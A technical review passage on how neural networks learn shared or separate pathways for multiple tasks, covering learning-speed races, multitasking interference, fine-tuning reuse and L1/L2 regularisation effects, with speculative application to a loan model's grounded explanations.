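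A two-layer example shows a mixed race directly. It is an illustration and does not come from their paper. Two tasks, A and B, each have one output, and both need the same input feature with signal strength $s$. A private path for task A has an input weight $p$ and an output weight $q$. Early in training the error is close to $s$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=sq,\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=sp$$

and if the two weights start equal, both grow as $e^{st}$. A shared path has one input weight $u$ and two output weights, both equal to $v$. Its input weight receives error from both tasks:

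$$\frac{du}{dt}=2sv,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=su$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives $d^2u/dt^2=2s^2u$, so the shared path grows as $e^{\sqrt2\,st}$. The falling error slows both paths by the same factor, so their relative growth stays the same throughout training.

The table gives the result when the input weights of both paths start at the same size. The output weights of the shared path start smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which makes its growth exactly exponential. The last column is for $s=2$ and inputs of unit variance.

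| Starting size | Private path when the shared path reaches 1 | Shared path's part of the final output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 55% |

The shared pathway always grows faster, but a network that starts with large weights finishes training before the difference in speed matters much. It therefore solves each task partly through the shared pathway and partly through pathways specific to that task.

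The shared path's advantage also depends on how similar the tasks are. If the features that A and B need have correlation $c$, the shared path grows at rate $s\sqrt{1+c}$. If both paths start at size 0.01, then by the time the shared path reaches 1, the private path has reached 0.43 for $c=0.5$ and 0.81 for $c=0.1$. At $c=0$ the shared path has no advantage. A negative correlation helps as much as a positive one, because one of the output weights can change sign. When the correlation is below 1, the shared path settles on a direction halfway between the two features, which solves neither task exactly. The network learns the difference between the features more slowly, at rate $s\sqrt{1-c}$.

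A linear network can keep the common part and add the difference later. Networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, may end up differently. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) worked out which solution has the smallest weights when a network learns two tasks jointly. If both tasks need an identical feature with strength 1, a shared path has a total squared weight of $2\sqrt2$ (about 2.8), while two separate paths need 4. A penalty on large weights therefore also favours sharing, regardless of which path learns faster. But when the features are correlated but not identical, the solution with the smallest weights uses entirely separate units. In their experiments with features of correlation 0.9, joint training beat training on the main task alone only when data for the main task was scarce. Similar features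 may therefore share a path early in training and still have separate units at the end, although Lippl and Lindsey did not follow individual units through training to check this.

### Small and large starting weights

The size of the starting weights also underlies the established distinction between rich and lazy learning. The race argument describes rich learning, in which a network starts with small weights and builds internal features suited to its tasks. In lazy learning, the network starts with large random weights, which already supply enough varied features that training can fit the data while changing those features only slightly.

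Saxe and colleagues tested this by training routing networks with starting weights of different scales. Every network reached zero error on the trained routes. With small starting weights, the loss fell in stages, and an item produced similar activity in the first hidden layer whichever input domain it came from. These networks also gave correct outputs on untrained routes. With large starting weights, the loss fell smoothly, each domain kept its own random-looking representation, and the networks failed on untrained routes.

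The small-weight networks succeed on new routes because each part of the route was trained as part of other routes. Training an input domain with any output domain teaches the network to map that input to the common representation, and training an output domain with any input domain teaches it to map the common representation to that output. This requires enough overlap in training, because with few trained routes the network learns the shared solution not much faster than the alternatives. In simulations with ten domains, networks reliably learned the shared solution once training covered about 40% of the routes.

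The same pattern appeared with images. Saxe and colleagues made 10,000 tasks from the MNIST set of handwritten digits by combining 100 scramblings of the pixels with 100 scramblings of the labels. They also made 1,600 tasks from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by combining 40 rotations with 40 label scramblings. Error on untrained routes fell to the level of trained ones when training covered about 40% of the routes, but only if the starting weights were small. On MNIST, networks with leaky ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01, needed about 25%.

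These are good tests of whether the domains use a common code, since a network with a separate code for each route could not answer on a new one. They are weaker evidence that a network will develop a shared pathway when none is built in. Every network was designed with a single hidden matrix that stayed open for every task, so training determined only whether the domains used the same directions within it.

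In *A Quantitative Approach to Predicting Representational Learning and Performance in Neural Networks*, Pyle, Musslick and colleagues (2023) independently found the same effect of starting scale in a network without such gates. They trained a network with 200 nonlinear hidden units on 12 tasks, one for each combination of four stimulus dimensions and three response dimensions. When the starting weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, the hidden activity for the 12 tasks formed four clusters, each containing the three tasks that used the same stimulus dimension. When the weights lay between −1 and 1, the tasks were roughly equally spaced, with some grouping by response. The evidence is a two-dimensional picture of the activity, which Pyle and colleagues checked over at least five runs. It doesn't show which tasks a lesion would impair.

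### Networks that set their own gates

Nobody specifies the gates in an ordinary network, but a ReLU unit contains one, because its output is its input $z$ multiplied by a switch that is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to match ReLU networks to gated linear ones. A match always exists, but it explains something only if a few gating patterns cover the whole dataset.

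In one experiment, ReLU networks learned to report the properties of an object in one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context, and others were specific to one. The trained networks matched a gated network with one common path and three further paths, each open in two of the three contexts. No neuron was specific to a single context. With four or five contexts, each further path was open in all contexts but one. Adding another hidden layer made the first layer completely shared.

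This arrangement shares more than the tasks seem to require. A path open in two contexts produces some wrong outputs in each, and the other paths learn to cancel them. Removing one path would therefore also remove corrections that other tasks depend on. Jarvis and colleagues showed that, for this dataset and one hidden layer, the gating pattern that matches the ReLU network learns fastest of all the patterns that network could implement. They ruled out most patterns mathematically and simulated the remaining two.

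Their smaller experiment shows that the solution that shares most is not always learned fastest. The data were four points arranged as an XOR problem, with a third input that separated the two classes by a gap of $2\Delta$. One gated network used two paths, each covering both points of a class, and another gave each point its own path. The ReLU network behaved like whichever gated network learned faster. When $\Delta$ fell below about 0.82, that was the network with four separate paths, even though a straight boundary could still divide the classes. A path's learning speed depends on both the strength of its signal and how much data passes through it, and the signal shared by the two points of each class was too weak for the broader paths to learn faster.

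### Lopsided weights, large steps and other optimisers

The race calculations also assume that competing paths start out alike. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, analysed a two-layer linear network in which two hidden neurons compete to learn the same mapping. For each neuron they measured the imbalance $\lambda$, which is the square of its output weight minus the summed squares of its input weights. With standardised inputs, a neuron's learning speed depends on

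$$k=\sqrt{4s^2+\lambda^2}$$

so a neuron with a much larger output weight than input weights learns sooner. If its lead is large enough, it finishes before the other neuron has begun. A private path could overcome the advantage of a shared one in the same way, although the experiment had one task and did not test that.

Another assumption is that training moves in infinitely small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, found that larger steps can partly undo the result of a race. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle at a solution where the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$. Dividing a signal equally among $H$ paths of $L$ layers, instead of concentrating it in one, multiplies the curvature by $H^{2/L-1}$. This factor is 0.79 for two paths of three layers, but 1 for any number of two-layer paths,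 so dividing the signal between those doesn't change the curvature. In their simulations with large steps, one path first took nearly all the signal. The weights then began to oscillate, which moved part of the signal to the other path. The same happened in small tanh networks. Kim and Lee studied interchangeable paths for a single task, so it remains a conjecture that private paths for different tasks would recover after losing to a shared one.

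The choice of optimiser may matter more for language models. Path counting predicts that the shared path learns faster because its weights receive larger gradients. But researchers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. In the extreme case, sign descent, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. In the two-task illustration, sign descent would enlarge the shared and private paths equally, so each would end up supplying about half of the output.

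In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network with Adam on two unrelated tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, although the difference in gradients would suggest ten times as long. In a simplified model of two competing tasks, the delay for the rarer one grew in proportion to the imbalance under ordinary gradient descent, levelled off at a factor of two under sign descent, and fell between these under Adam. They did not examine shared and private paths for the same task, but their results are a reason to expect a weaker race under Adam than the equations predict.

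### Adding a task to a trained network

When a trained network gets a new objective, the paths that are already large have a head start. Suppose a path with an input weight of 1 already computes the feature that a new task needs, and the correct output is that feature multiplied by 1. Then only a new output weight has to grow. If the input weight stays fixed, the output weight follows $1-e^{-t}$ and reaches 63% of its target by $t=1$. By then, the weights of a new path that started at 0.01 have grown to at most 0.027, so that path contributes less than a thousandth of the correct output. The old path learns the task first because of its head start, and the number of tasks that use it hardly matters.

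The old path also has an advantage when the feature it computes is only similar to the one the new task needs. If the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the old path can quickly account for 81% of the variance in the correct output. Training then has to use the remaining error to build a new path or reshape the old one.

The bank's loan model may face this situation when it learns to explain its decisions. Any paths it already has for judging loans and for writing plausible reasons have a head start over new ones. If the plausible reasons nearly always agree with the explanations in the training data, the path that produces them leaves little error, so the training signal for connecting the explanations to the actual assessment is weak. The theory then predicts that the model will reuse an existing path, but which one depends on what pretraining left behind and how well each path fits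 the new data.

Lippl and Lindsey compared joint training with pretraining followed by fine-tuning (further training on a new task). Both favoured features that the two tasks had in common. But fine-tuned ReLU networks also benefited from old features that were only correlated with the ones they needed, because training could rotate those features towards the new task. This benefit disappeared when the old features were much stronger than the new task required.

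How much a network reuses depends partly on the scale of its weights before pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, studied linear networks in which each input feature has its own path and fine-tuning begins with fresh output weights. They identified four regimes:

- With large starting or output weights, the network learns lazily and pretraining has no effect on which features it uses.
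- With small weights overall but relatively large ones in the first layer, it reuses the old features almost unchanged.
- With a very small first layer relative to the second, it selects a few useful features, whether or not pretraining used them.
- At intermediate settings, it favours old features and can still refine them or select among them.

A network cannot have both the strongest preference for old features and the strongest tendency to select only a few features. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) show in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* that fine-tuning a similar model can require little data. If pretraining has picked out relevant features with the correct signs, fine-tuning needs about as little data as a statistical method that is given the list of features pretraining used.

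Anguita and colleagues also tested their predictions on a standard image network. They pretrained it on 98 categories of photographs and fine-tuned it on the remaining two, repeating this with 50 random splits. Shrinking the early layers before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning. The final layer's activity also occupied fewer dimensions afterwards, and most of those came from pretraining. These measurements support the idea that the network reused its old representation, but fine-tuning was scored only on the new task. The loan model has to keep making decisions while it learns to explain them, so changing a shared pathway to improve its explanations could also alter its decisions.

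## Networks that must perform two tasks at the same time

A network learns quickly when its tasks share a pathway, but it can fail when it has to use that pathway for two tasks at once. Most of the networks described so far learned several tasks but performed them one at a time. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) reserves the word "multitasking" for executing several tasks in a single pass through the network. The summed loss covers both cases, because its two terms can come from separate examples or from two outputs that the network produces together. Tasks can interfere with each other while they run only if the network produces both outputs together.

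Much of the research on networks that must perform two tasks at the same time comes from a group around Jonathan Cohen at Princeton. They want to explain why people can walk and talk at once but cannot do two sums in their heads at once. They argue that the two sums need the same representations.

### Crosstalk in a colour-naming network

In the Stroop task, a standard psychology test, people see a colour word in coloured ink, such as GREEN in red ink, and either name the ink colour or read the word. In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues add key presses as a second way to respond. This makes four tasks: saying the colour, saying the word, pressing a key for the colour, and pressing a key for the word.

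The most compact network for these tasks has one group of hidden units for the ink colour and one for the word, and connects each group to both the voice and the hand. To say the colour, the network activates the colour group and the voice output. If it has to say the colour and press the key for the word at the same time, both groups and both outputs must be active, so the voice and the hand each receive "red" from the colour group and "green" from the word group. This is crosstalk, the interference that arises when two tasks use the same representation at the same time.

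Henselman-Petrusek, Segert and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry of Shared Representations*, write each task as a list of the parts it activates. In the order colour, word, voice, hand, the pair just described adds up to

$$\underbrace{(1,0,1,0)}_{\text{say colour}}+\underbrace{(0,1,0,1)}_{\text{press for word}}=(1,1,1,1)$$

and the opposite pair adds up to

$$\underbrace{(0,1,1,0)}_{\text{say word}}+\underbrace{(1,0,0,1)}_{\text{press for colour}}=(1,1,1,1).$$

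The sums are identical, so the network's state does not determine which input should go to which output.

A separate code avoids this by giving every combination of input and output its own hidden group. Saying the colour then activates a colour group that connects only to the voice, and pressing for the word activates a word group that connects only to the hand. In the smallest version of the example, the separate code needs eight hidden units instead of four, and sixteen connections instead of eight. In general, $N$ kinds of input and $K$ kinds of output need $N$ groups under the shared code and $NK$ under the separate one. Ravi and colleagues call the shared code a minimal basis set and the separate code a tensor product.

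*Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility* (2026) notes that separate codes also generalise poorly, because what a network learns on one task does not carry over to overlapping tasks. The routing networks with large starting weights failed on untrained routes for the same reason.

People show a similar pattern. Musslick and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which participants learned to repeat spoken words while typing a text they could see. They found it virtually impossible to type the spoken words while reading the text aloud, even after extensive practice. Both conditions used the same inputs and outputs but paired them differently.

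### The price of running tasks together

The race between pathways gives this trade-off a simple formula. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, analysed a gated linear network with $M$ kinds of input and $M$ kinds of output. If all $M$ tasks that use an input share its hidden weights, those weights learn $\sqrt M$ times as fast as they would for a single task. To let the network run $Q$ tasks at once, the experimenter divides the outputs into $Q$ sets and gives each set its own hidden units. Now only $M/Q$ tasks share each group of weights, and the training time $t$ follows

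$$t^2\propto \frac{Q}{M}.$$

A network that can run four tasks at once therefore takes twice as long to train as one that can run only one.

The same paper tested the trade-off in nonlinear networks with 100 hidden units, trained on nine tasks. Each task mapped five input features to one of five responses, and the experimenters varied how many features tasks with different outputs shared. They trained 100 networks at each of six levels of overlap, always on one task at a time. When tasks shared more features, the networks learned more similar representations for them and were worse at performing two at once. The later manuscript by Musslick and colleagues reports that overlap also sped up learning, especially at the highest levels.

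This alone doesn't show that shared representations cause either effect, since tasks with common features might be easier to learn for other reasons. The group therefore kept the tasks fixed and varied the starting weights, so that some networks began with similar representations for different tasks and others with distinct ones. When the tasks used exactly the same features, the networks that started with more similar representations learned faster and multitasked less accurately. Across 40 settings of the starting weights, the number of training rounds a network needed had a correlation of 0.80 with its multitasking accuracy. The correlation was only 0.31 with 80% overlap and 0.26 with none, and neither was statistically significant. Sharing still impaired multitasking in those networks but no longer made learning much faster, so the trade-off exists only when the tasks have a lot in common.

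### Training that punishes interference

Musslick and colleagues then tested what would lead a network to use separate circuits instead of shared ones. They built networks for nine tasks, one for each pairing of three kinds of input with three kinds of output, and made nine copies of each of 100 starting networks. One copy trained on a single task at a time. The other eight spent between 20% and 80% of their training on three tasks at once. Four of these eight copies received congruent stimuli, in which different inputs called for the same response, as when the word RED appears in red ink, and the other four received incongruent stimuli, such as GREEN in red ink.

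The table shows the average correlation between the hidden activity of tasks that use the same kind of input. A lower number means more separation.

| Training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One task at a time | 0.77 |
| 20% to 80% simultaneous, congruent | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| 20% simultaneous, incongruent | 0.42 |
| 80% simultaneous, incongruent | 0.34 |

Simultaneous practice with congruent stimuli barely separated the two tasks' representations, and more of it did not steadily lower the correlation between them. Crosstalk also occurs with these stimuli, but the stray signal favors the correct response, so it adds nothing to the loss. With incongruent stimuli, the stray signal causes errors, and training moves the representations apart. Most of this change was present when only a fifth of the training was simultaneous practice with incongruent stimuli.

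Tasks separate when the loss penalizes interference between them. Turner and Barak's parallel regime fits this, since a network that receives independent pulses for two tasks must store two values at once. Correlated activity alone would be weak evidence of sharing, but here multitasking accuracy changed with the correlation. Networks that practiced the tasks simultaneously more often were better at multitasking, and the improvement was larger with incongruent stimuli. They also took longer to learn the individual tasks.

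Networks may lose this separation once they no longer have to perform tasks simultaneously. Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues measured sharing by how far the average activity for four tasks departs from the pattern in the sums above, where the two opposite pairs are equal. In one comparison, a network with a departure of 0.01 had an error of 0.33 when it performed five tasks at once, while a network with a departure of 0.62 had an error of 0.06. They then alternated periods of single-task and simultaneous training in ten networks. Multitasking error rose and fell over training, and its correlation with the sharing measure was 0.96. This suggests that the networks lost some of their separation whenever they returned to single-task training. Turner and Barak's separate attractors, however, survived a change to a loss that no longer required them. The two experiments differ in too many ways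 to say why their results differ.

### A deep network that locates and names objects

The networks above have one hidden layer and artificial stimuli. Ravi and colleagues repeated the main experiments with a deep convolutional network, a standard design for images, in a simulated ocean containing whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. The network's inputs were those a drone would have, a camera image and a GPS position, and its outputs were a location in the image and a type of object. Each of the four tasks linked one input to one output, so the network could, for example, classify the object in the image while locating a GPS position in the same image.

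A task signal multiplied the activity of every hidden layer:

$$h_{i+1}=g\big((W_ih_i+b_i)\odot c_i\big)$$

Here $c_i$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each unit, and the list depends on the current task. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying unit by unit, and $g$ is the network's nonlinear function. Two tasks with similar lists use the same units.

In one experiment, Ravi and colleagues fixed these lists so that the tasks shared between 0% and 100% of their hidden units. More overlap made learning faster and multitasking worse. Even with no overlap, the networks made some errors when multitasking. Ravi and colleagues attribute the remaining interference to single-task training. The Stroop-style networks suggest that practising one task at a time also teaches a network to suppress the outputs it isn't using, which interferes when it needs two outputs together.

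In the other experiment, the network learned its own lists. The values in these lists started high for every task, which favoured sharing, and the share of simultaneous training ranged from 0% to 90%. All versions saw the same examples in the same order and differed only in how often the network processed two tasks in one pass instead of separate passes. More simultaneous training slowed learning and made the task representations less correlated, especially in the later layers. Ravi and colleagues suggest that the later layers contribute more directly to the interference. Tasks may therefore share the early processing of an image and separate only near the outputs.

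Separating tasks isn't always worthwhile. Ravi and colleagues also built a learner that chose between the two types of training and had its reward divided by $1+c$ whenever it performed tasks in turn, so taking turns left the reward unchanged at $c=0$ and halved it at $c=1$. As $c$ rose, the learner chose single-task training less often. *Efficiency of learning vs processing*, a 2018 conference paper, reports a related result for an idealised learner that maximises expected reward. Under a wide range of conditions, this learner gives up the ability to multitask later in exchange for learning faster now.

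### Why a larger network doesn't help much

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2021) show in *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* that when tasks share parts of a network, making the network bigger helps it run many tasks at once less than one might expect. They draw each task as a line from an input to an output. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other. Saying the colour and pressing a key for the word conflict in this indirect way, because a third task, reading the word aloud, links the word to the voice.

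A network can run only as many tasks at once as there are in its largest set of tasks that don't conflict. Petri and colleagues tested this limit on 400 networks with between 4 and 30 tasks. They fixed the weights so that tasks with the same input had to share its representation. Accuracy fell once the number of simultaneous tasks exceeded the predicted limit.

This limit grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it applies only to the best possible choice of tasks. An ordinary choice fares much worse, as a simplified version of their calculation shows. Suppose the network has learned a fraction $\rho$ of all possible links between inputs and outputs, at random, and someone picks $n$ tasks with different inputs and different outputs. None of the $n$ inputs may have a learned link to any of the other $n-1$ outputs, so the chance that all the tasks can run together is

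$$P=(1-\rho)^{n(n-1)}.$$

With $\rho=0.2$ this is 64% for two tasks, 26% for three, 7% for four and about 1% for five. A larger network with the same density of links has more tasks to choose from, but a random set of a given number of tasks is just as likely to conflict, because the formula does not include network size. If each task instead conflicts with a fixed number of others as the network grows, Petri and colleagues find that the result depends weakly on size, with the same overall pattern.

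These limits apply to networks that keep sharing. A network can escape them by learning separate representations, or by performing its tasks in turn.

### Acting first and explaining afterwards

Performing two tasks in turn does not remove interference if activity from the first is still present when the second begins. Musslick and colleagues simulated this by mixing each unit's current input with a fraction $p$ of its earlier input. They trained 20 networks on single tasks and then had them perform two in quick succession. The networks were slower on the second task when it closely followed the first, and the delay was larger for pairs of tasks that conflict through a third task. Training networks to perform tasks simultaneously separated the tasks' representations, and the delay then appeared only when $p$ was 0.8 or more.

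The bank's loan model also works in this order, since it decides on an application and then explains the decision. None of these experiments involved a network that describes its own processing, so applying them to the loan model is inference. With no penalty on overlap between its two tasks, the model is more like the networks that practised one task at a time, which shared whatever their tasks had in common. Both the decision and the explanation depend on the same application, so one would expect them to share representations of the applicant's debt and income. (Sharing can still cause conflict during training. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the neurons a language model activates for one task are also active for others, and attributes the interference to tasks that pull the weights in different directions.)

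However, sharing inputs with a decision does not make an explanation grounded. In the Stroop network, naming the colour and pressing a key for it use the same colour group, but the spoken response reveals nothing about which key the network presses, because the connection from colour to key lies further on, in weights that the spoken response never uses. Similarly, the loan model could use the same representation of an applicant's debt for both tasks and still explain its decisions without using the step that determined how much the debt counted. Disrupting that representation would change both the decision and the explanation, but the circuit they share would only read the application.

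A grounded explanation has to use some trace of the decision. In the simulations, such traces were only a nuisance because the second task was unrelated to the first, but they are useful to the loan model, which has to explain its own decision. While it writes the explanation, a language model can still draw on the activity it stored when it read the application and made the decision. Training should therefore favour using that activity if the explanations in the training data are hard to predict without it.

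Some explanations may create conflict. To state that a higher income would have led to approval, the model has to handle both the actual income and an imagined one. A network with a single income representation could not hold both at once, and the loss would penalize the resulting errors, much as it did with incongruent stimuli. But a transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, so it could process the two incomes at different positions with a single circuit. Ravi and colleagues mention that their own networks could similarly avoid conflict by running each task on its own copy of the network. Training may therefore put little pressure on the model to form separate circuits, even for these explanations.

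The congruent stimuli are probably the closest parallel to the loan model's training. With them, the two tasks still shared most of their circuits, because the stray signal was usually right, as stock explanations of loan decisions usually are. Incongruent examples changed the small networks substantially even when they made up only a fifth of the training, so a modest number of loans for which the stock explanation is wrong might be enough to change the loan model. But the incongruent examples led the small networks to separate two tasks, whereas the loan model would have to learn to connect its explanation to its decision.

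## Small networks trained on several arithmetic rules

Conflict between tasks can lead a network to separate them, as it did in the colour-naming networks. Regularisation, a training penalty usually on the size of the weights, can have a similar effect. Two 2026 studies varied such a penalty in small networks that learned several arithmetic rules at once. In one, which relied mainly on an L1 penalty (the sum of the absolute values of the weights), the networks came to use different weights for different rules in their deeper layers. The other used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and works much like an L2 penalty (the sum of the squared weights). It is harder to tell whether those networks kept their tasks separate.

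### Finding the weights behind each rule

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units on five rules: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each input was a pair of seven-bit binary numbers. The network output the last seven bits of all five answers in a single pass, with a separate block of seven output units for each rule. The design did not assign hidden units to particular rules.

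To find the weights a rule depends on, they set each of the network's 194,700 weights to zero in turn and measured the mean squared change in that rule's outputs. For each rule, they then kept the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects, except any that had almost no effect, and set all the others to zero at once. This subnetwork usually kept much of its accuracy on its own rule and did worse on the other rules. The results were similar for logical rules, for sums on pictures of handwritten digits, and in a tiny transformer.

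These accuracies are the share of individual bits that are correct, so guessing scores about 50%, and higher on squares because their second-lowest bit is always 0. A subnetwork can therefore lose a rule completely and still score well above zero on it.

Shi and colleagues also scored how specialised each layer was. Let $p_{r,q}$ be the share of weight $q$'s total importance that goes to rule $r$. The specialisation of that weight is

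$$z_q=\frac{\sum_r p_{r,q}^2-\frac15}{1-\frac15}$$

and the layer's modularity score $M$ is the average of $z_q$, with important weights counting for more. A weight that matters to one rule alone has $z_q=1$. One that matters equally to two rules has 0.375, and one that matters equally to all five has 0. The score ignores a weight's importance for any rule in which the weight misses the top quarter, so it can overstate specialisation.

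### Specialisation in the deeper layers

Without a penalty, the median scores at the end of training were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 for the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers, about what a layer would score if each of its weights served two or three rules equally. A mild L1 penalty raised the second and third layers' scores to 0.44 and 0.48. With a penalty five times as strong, the third layer's score rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.88 after 5,000. A weight with 95% of its importance for one rule and 5% for another would score about the same. Doubling that penalty made no difference to the third layer. The second layer levelled off at intermediate scores, and the first stayed much less specialised.

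The networks' layout may produce some of this pattern, but it isn't enough to separate the rules. A change to an early weight passes through two further densely connected layers, where it can spread to every rule's outputs, whereas the third layer feeds directly into outputs that each belong to a single rule. But the networks without a penalty had the same layout, and their third layer was no more specialised than their first.

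Shi and colleagues suggest that the early layers compute features of the two numbers that several rules need, and that further processing makes the rules' requirements easier to tell apart. Their mathematical argument for this covers a simplified linear model and assumes that the features a rule needs are sufficiently distinguishable from those it doesn't.

An L2 penalty left larger subnetworks than the L1 penalty did. These preserved their own rules less well, and the deeper layers were less specialised. The reported comparison uses one nominal strength for both penalties, but at a weight of 0.05 the L2 penalty pulls a tenth as hard towards zero as the L1 penalty. A stronger L2 penalty might have narrowed the gap, though there is still reason to expect a difference at any strength.

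### Why L1 removes weights and L2 only shrinks them

Take a single weight $w$, and suppose that the data alone would set it to $c$. Adding each penalty in turn gives

$$\min_w\;\tfrac12(w-c)^2+\lambda|w|\;\Rightarrow\; w=\operatorname{sign}(c)\max(|c|-\lambda,\,0)$$

$$\min_w\;\tfrac12(w-c)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2\;\Rightarrow\; w=\frac{c}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, a useful weight of 1 becomes 0.9 under L1 and 0.91 under L2. A marginal weight of 0.05 becomes exactly 0 under L1 but 0.045 under L2. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard on weights of any size, so a weight that reduces the error too little goes to zero. The L2 pull weakens as the weight shrinks, so a weight that is only slightly useful stays small but nonzero.

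L1 also favours a particular way of arranging the weights. In the two-neuron example from the start of this report, each neuron mixed the quantities $a$ and $b$, and the output stage recovered them with four weights of size $1/\sqrt2$. If each neuron carried one quantity instead, the output stage would need two weights of 1 and two of 0. The squared weights add up to 2 in both arrangements, so L2 is indifferent between them. The absolute values add up to 2.83 for the mixed neurons and 2 for the unmixed ones, so L1 prefers a neuron for each task. (Real ReLU networks cannot rotate their activity as freely as this linear example.)

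Silencing single weights is a good way to find the kind of separation that L1 encourages but can miss other kinds, which limits the comparison with L2. Networks trained with L2 could keep their rules in different subspaces that cut across the neurons, like the tanh networks whose tasks were separate only after a rotation. Shi and colleagues found that L1 separates the rules weight by weight, but they did not look for separate subspaces in the L2 networks, which may or may not have them.

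Weight decay may encourage tasks to share neurons. Lippl and Lindsey calculate that when two tasks need the same feature, one shared path has a smaller sum of squared weights than two private paths. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) shows that weight decay favours networks in which each neuron contributes to every output over networks that give different outputs separate sets of neurons. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) finds that one task can influence another's solution even when the tasks are not similar.

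L1 also allows sharing. If it covers a neuron's input weights as well as its output weights, as it did in the arithmetic networks, one shared neuron incurs a smaller penalty than two separate neurons that compute the same thing. L1 removes connections that contribute little. This is consistent with the early layers, which stayed shared under a penalty strong enough to divide up the third layer.

### Giving one rule more weight

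Giving one task more weight in the loss would be a more direct way to influence the division of labour. Shi and colleagues multiplied the loss for one rule by five, keeping the L1 penalty. Emphasising $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ improved the average accuracy of all five rules. Emphasising $a^2$ or $b^2$ improved that rule at the expense of the others, and emphasising $a+b$ made all five worse. The rules' subnetworks were less specialised in the networks where emphasising a square had hurt the other rules. This pattern doesn't support the idea that a task with more weight gets a more isolated circuit, though it may not be general, because these networks trained with a learning rate at least 50 times as high as in the other experiments.

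### Rebuilding one rule from the others

If a subnetwork really computes addition, it should still do so when its input comes from a new source. Shi and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the composite rule $a(a+b)$ in two ways. In the first, the addition subnetwork computed $a+b$, and the multiplication subnetwork received the result along with $a$. In the second, separate subnetworks computed $a^2$ and $ab$, and the addition subnetwork added them. Keeping only the last seven bits at each step introduces no error, because the last seven bits of a sum or product depend only on the last seven bits of the numbers being added or multiplied.

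Neither version needed retraining. With the two stronger L1 penalties, both matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on $a(a+b)$, though in the worst case the full network got only 78% of the bits right.

Recombination also worked in networks trained without any penalty, although their subnetworks were much larger. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the penalty made the computations separable. Chaining two copies of the whole network, using the addition outputs of one and the multiplication outputs of the other, might have worked just as well, but that comparison is missing. The test also doesn't show how the network itself computes $a(a+b)$, because the experimenters connected the parts, and the trained network may never pass its own sum to its own multiplication.

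### Three tasks modulo 97

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers with two layers and about 300,000 weights on $x+y$, $xy$ and $x^2+y^2$, all modulo 97 (the remainder after division by 97). Each task had its own output head, a matrix that turns 128 activations into scores for the 97 possible answers, and the tasks shared the rest of the network. Training used half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers.

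Networks often learn such tasks by grokking: they memorise the training examples and only much later begin to answer unseen ones correctly. Xu recorded the step at which accuracy on unseen pairs reached 90%. With the strongest weight decay, three runs gave these results:

| Run | Multiplication | Sum of squares | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,900 | 24,800 | 30,500 |
| 2 | 15,700 | 17,500 | 19,000 |
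| 3 | 12,300 | 13,000 | 13,900 |

Xu attributes this order to structure that the sum of squares shares with multiplication. With weaker weight decay, the order often did not hold. Multiplication came first or tied for first in 14 of the 15 runs with some weight decay, but only 6 of the 15 followed the full order without ties.

The order could also reflect how hard each task is, but difficulty alone doesn't explain it. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), transformers trained on a single task needed an average of 35,200 steps for multiplication and 50,800 for addition. In Xu's single-task runs, though, addition and multiplication took about equally long. The sum of squares was fastest in those runs, at 2,000 to 2,500 steps, yet it took longer than multiplication in joint training.

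Whatever these arithmetic tasks shared did not make them easier to learn together, which is awkward for the idea of a shared pathway. All three tasks took at least four times as many steps together as in the single-task runs, although the race between pathways would lead one to expect faster learning. Shi and colleagues also found that joint training lowered accuracy in a short benchmark, where jointly trained networks got 76% of the bits right and separate networks for the same five rules got 87%.

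### What happens without weight decay

None of the networks trained without weight decay generalised within their budgets of 50,000 to 250,000 steps. According to Xu, a network that has memorised its training data has almost no error left to correct, and weight decay pushes it towards a general solution with smaller weights. The networks may also have needed more steps, since one run with the weakest decay took more than 225,000 to generalise.

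Xu took one of the resulting networks and restored the starting values of the half of its weights that had changed least in training. Accuracy fell to chance, although those weights accounted for only 0.7% of the total squared change. In the L1 networks, by contrast, the subnetwork for $a(a+b)$ could be as small as 1.1% of the weights. The tasks and designs also differ, but one would expect this contrast if L2 shrinks marginal weights without removing them.

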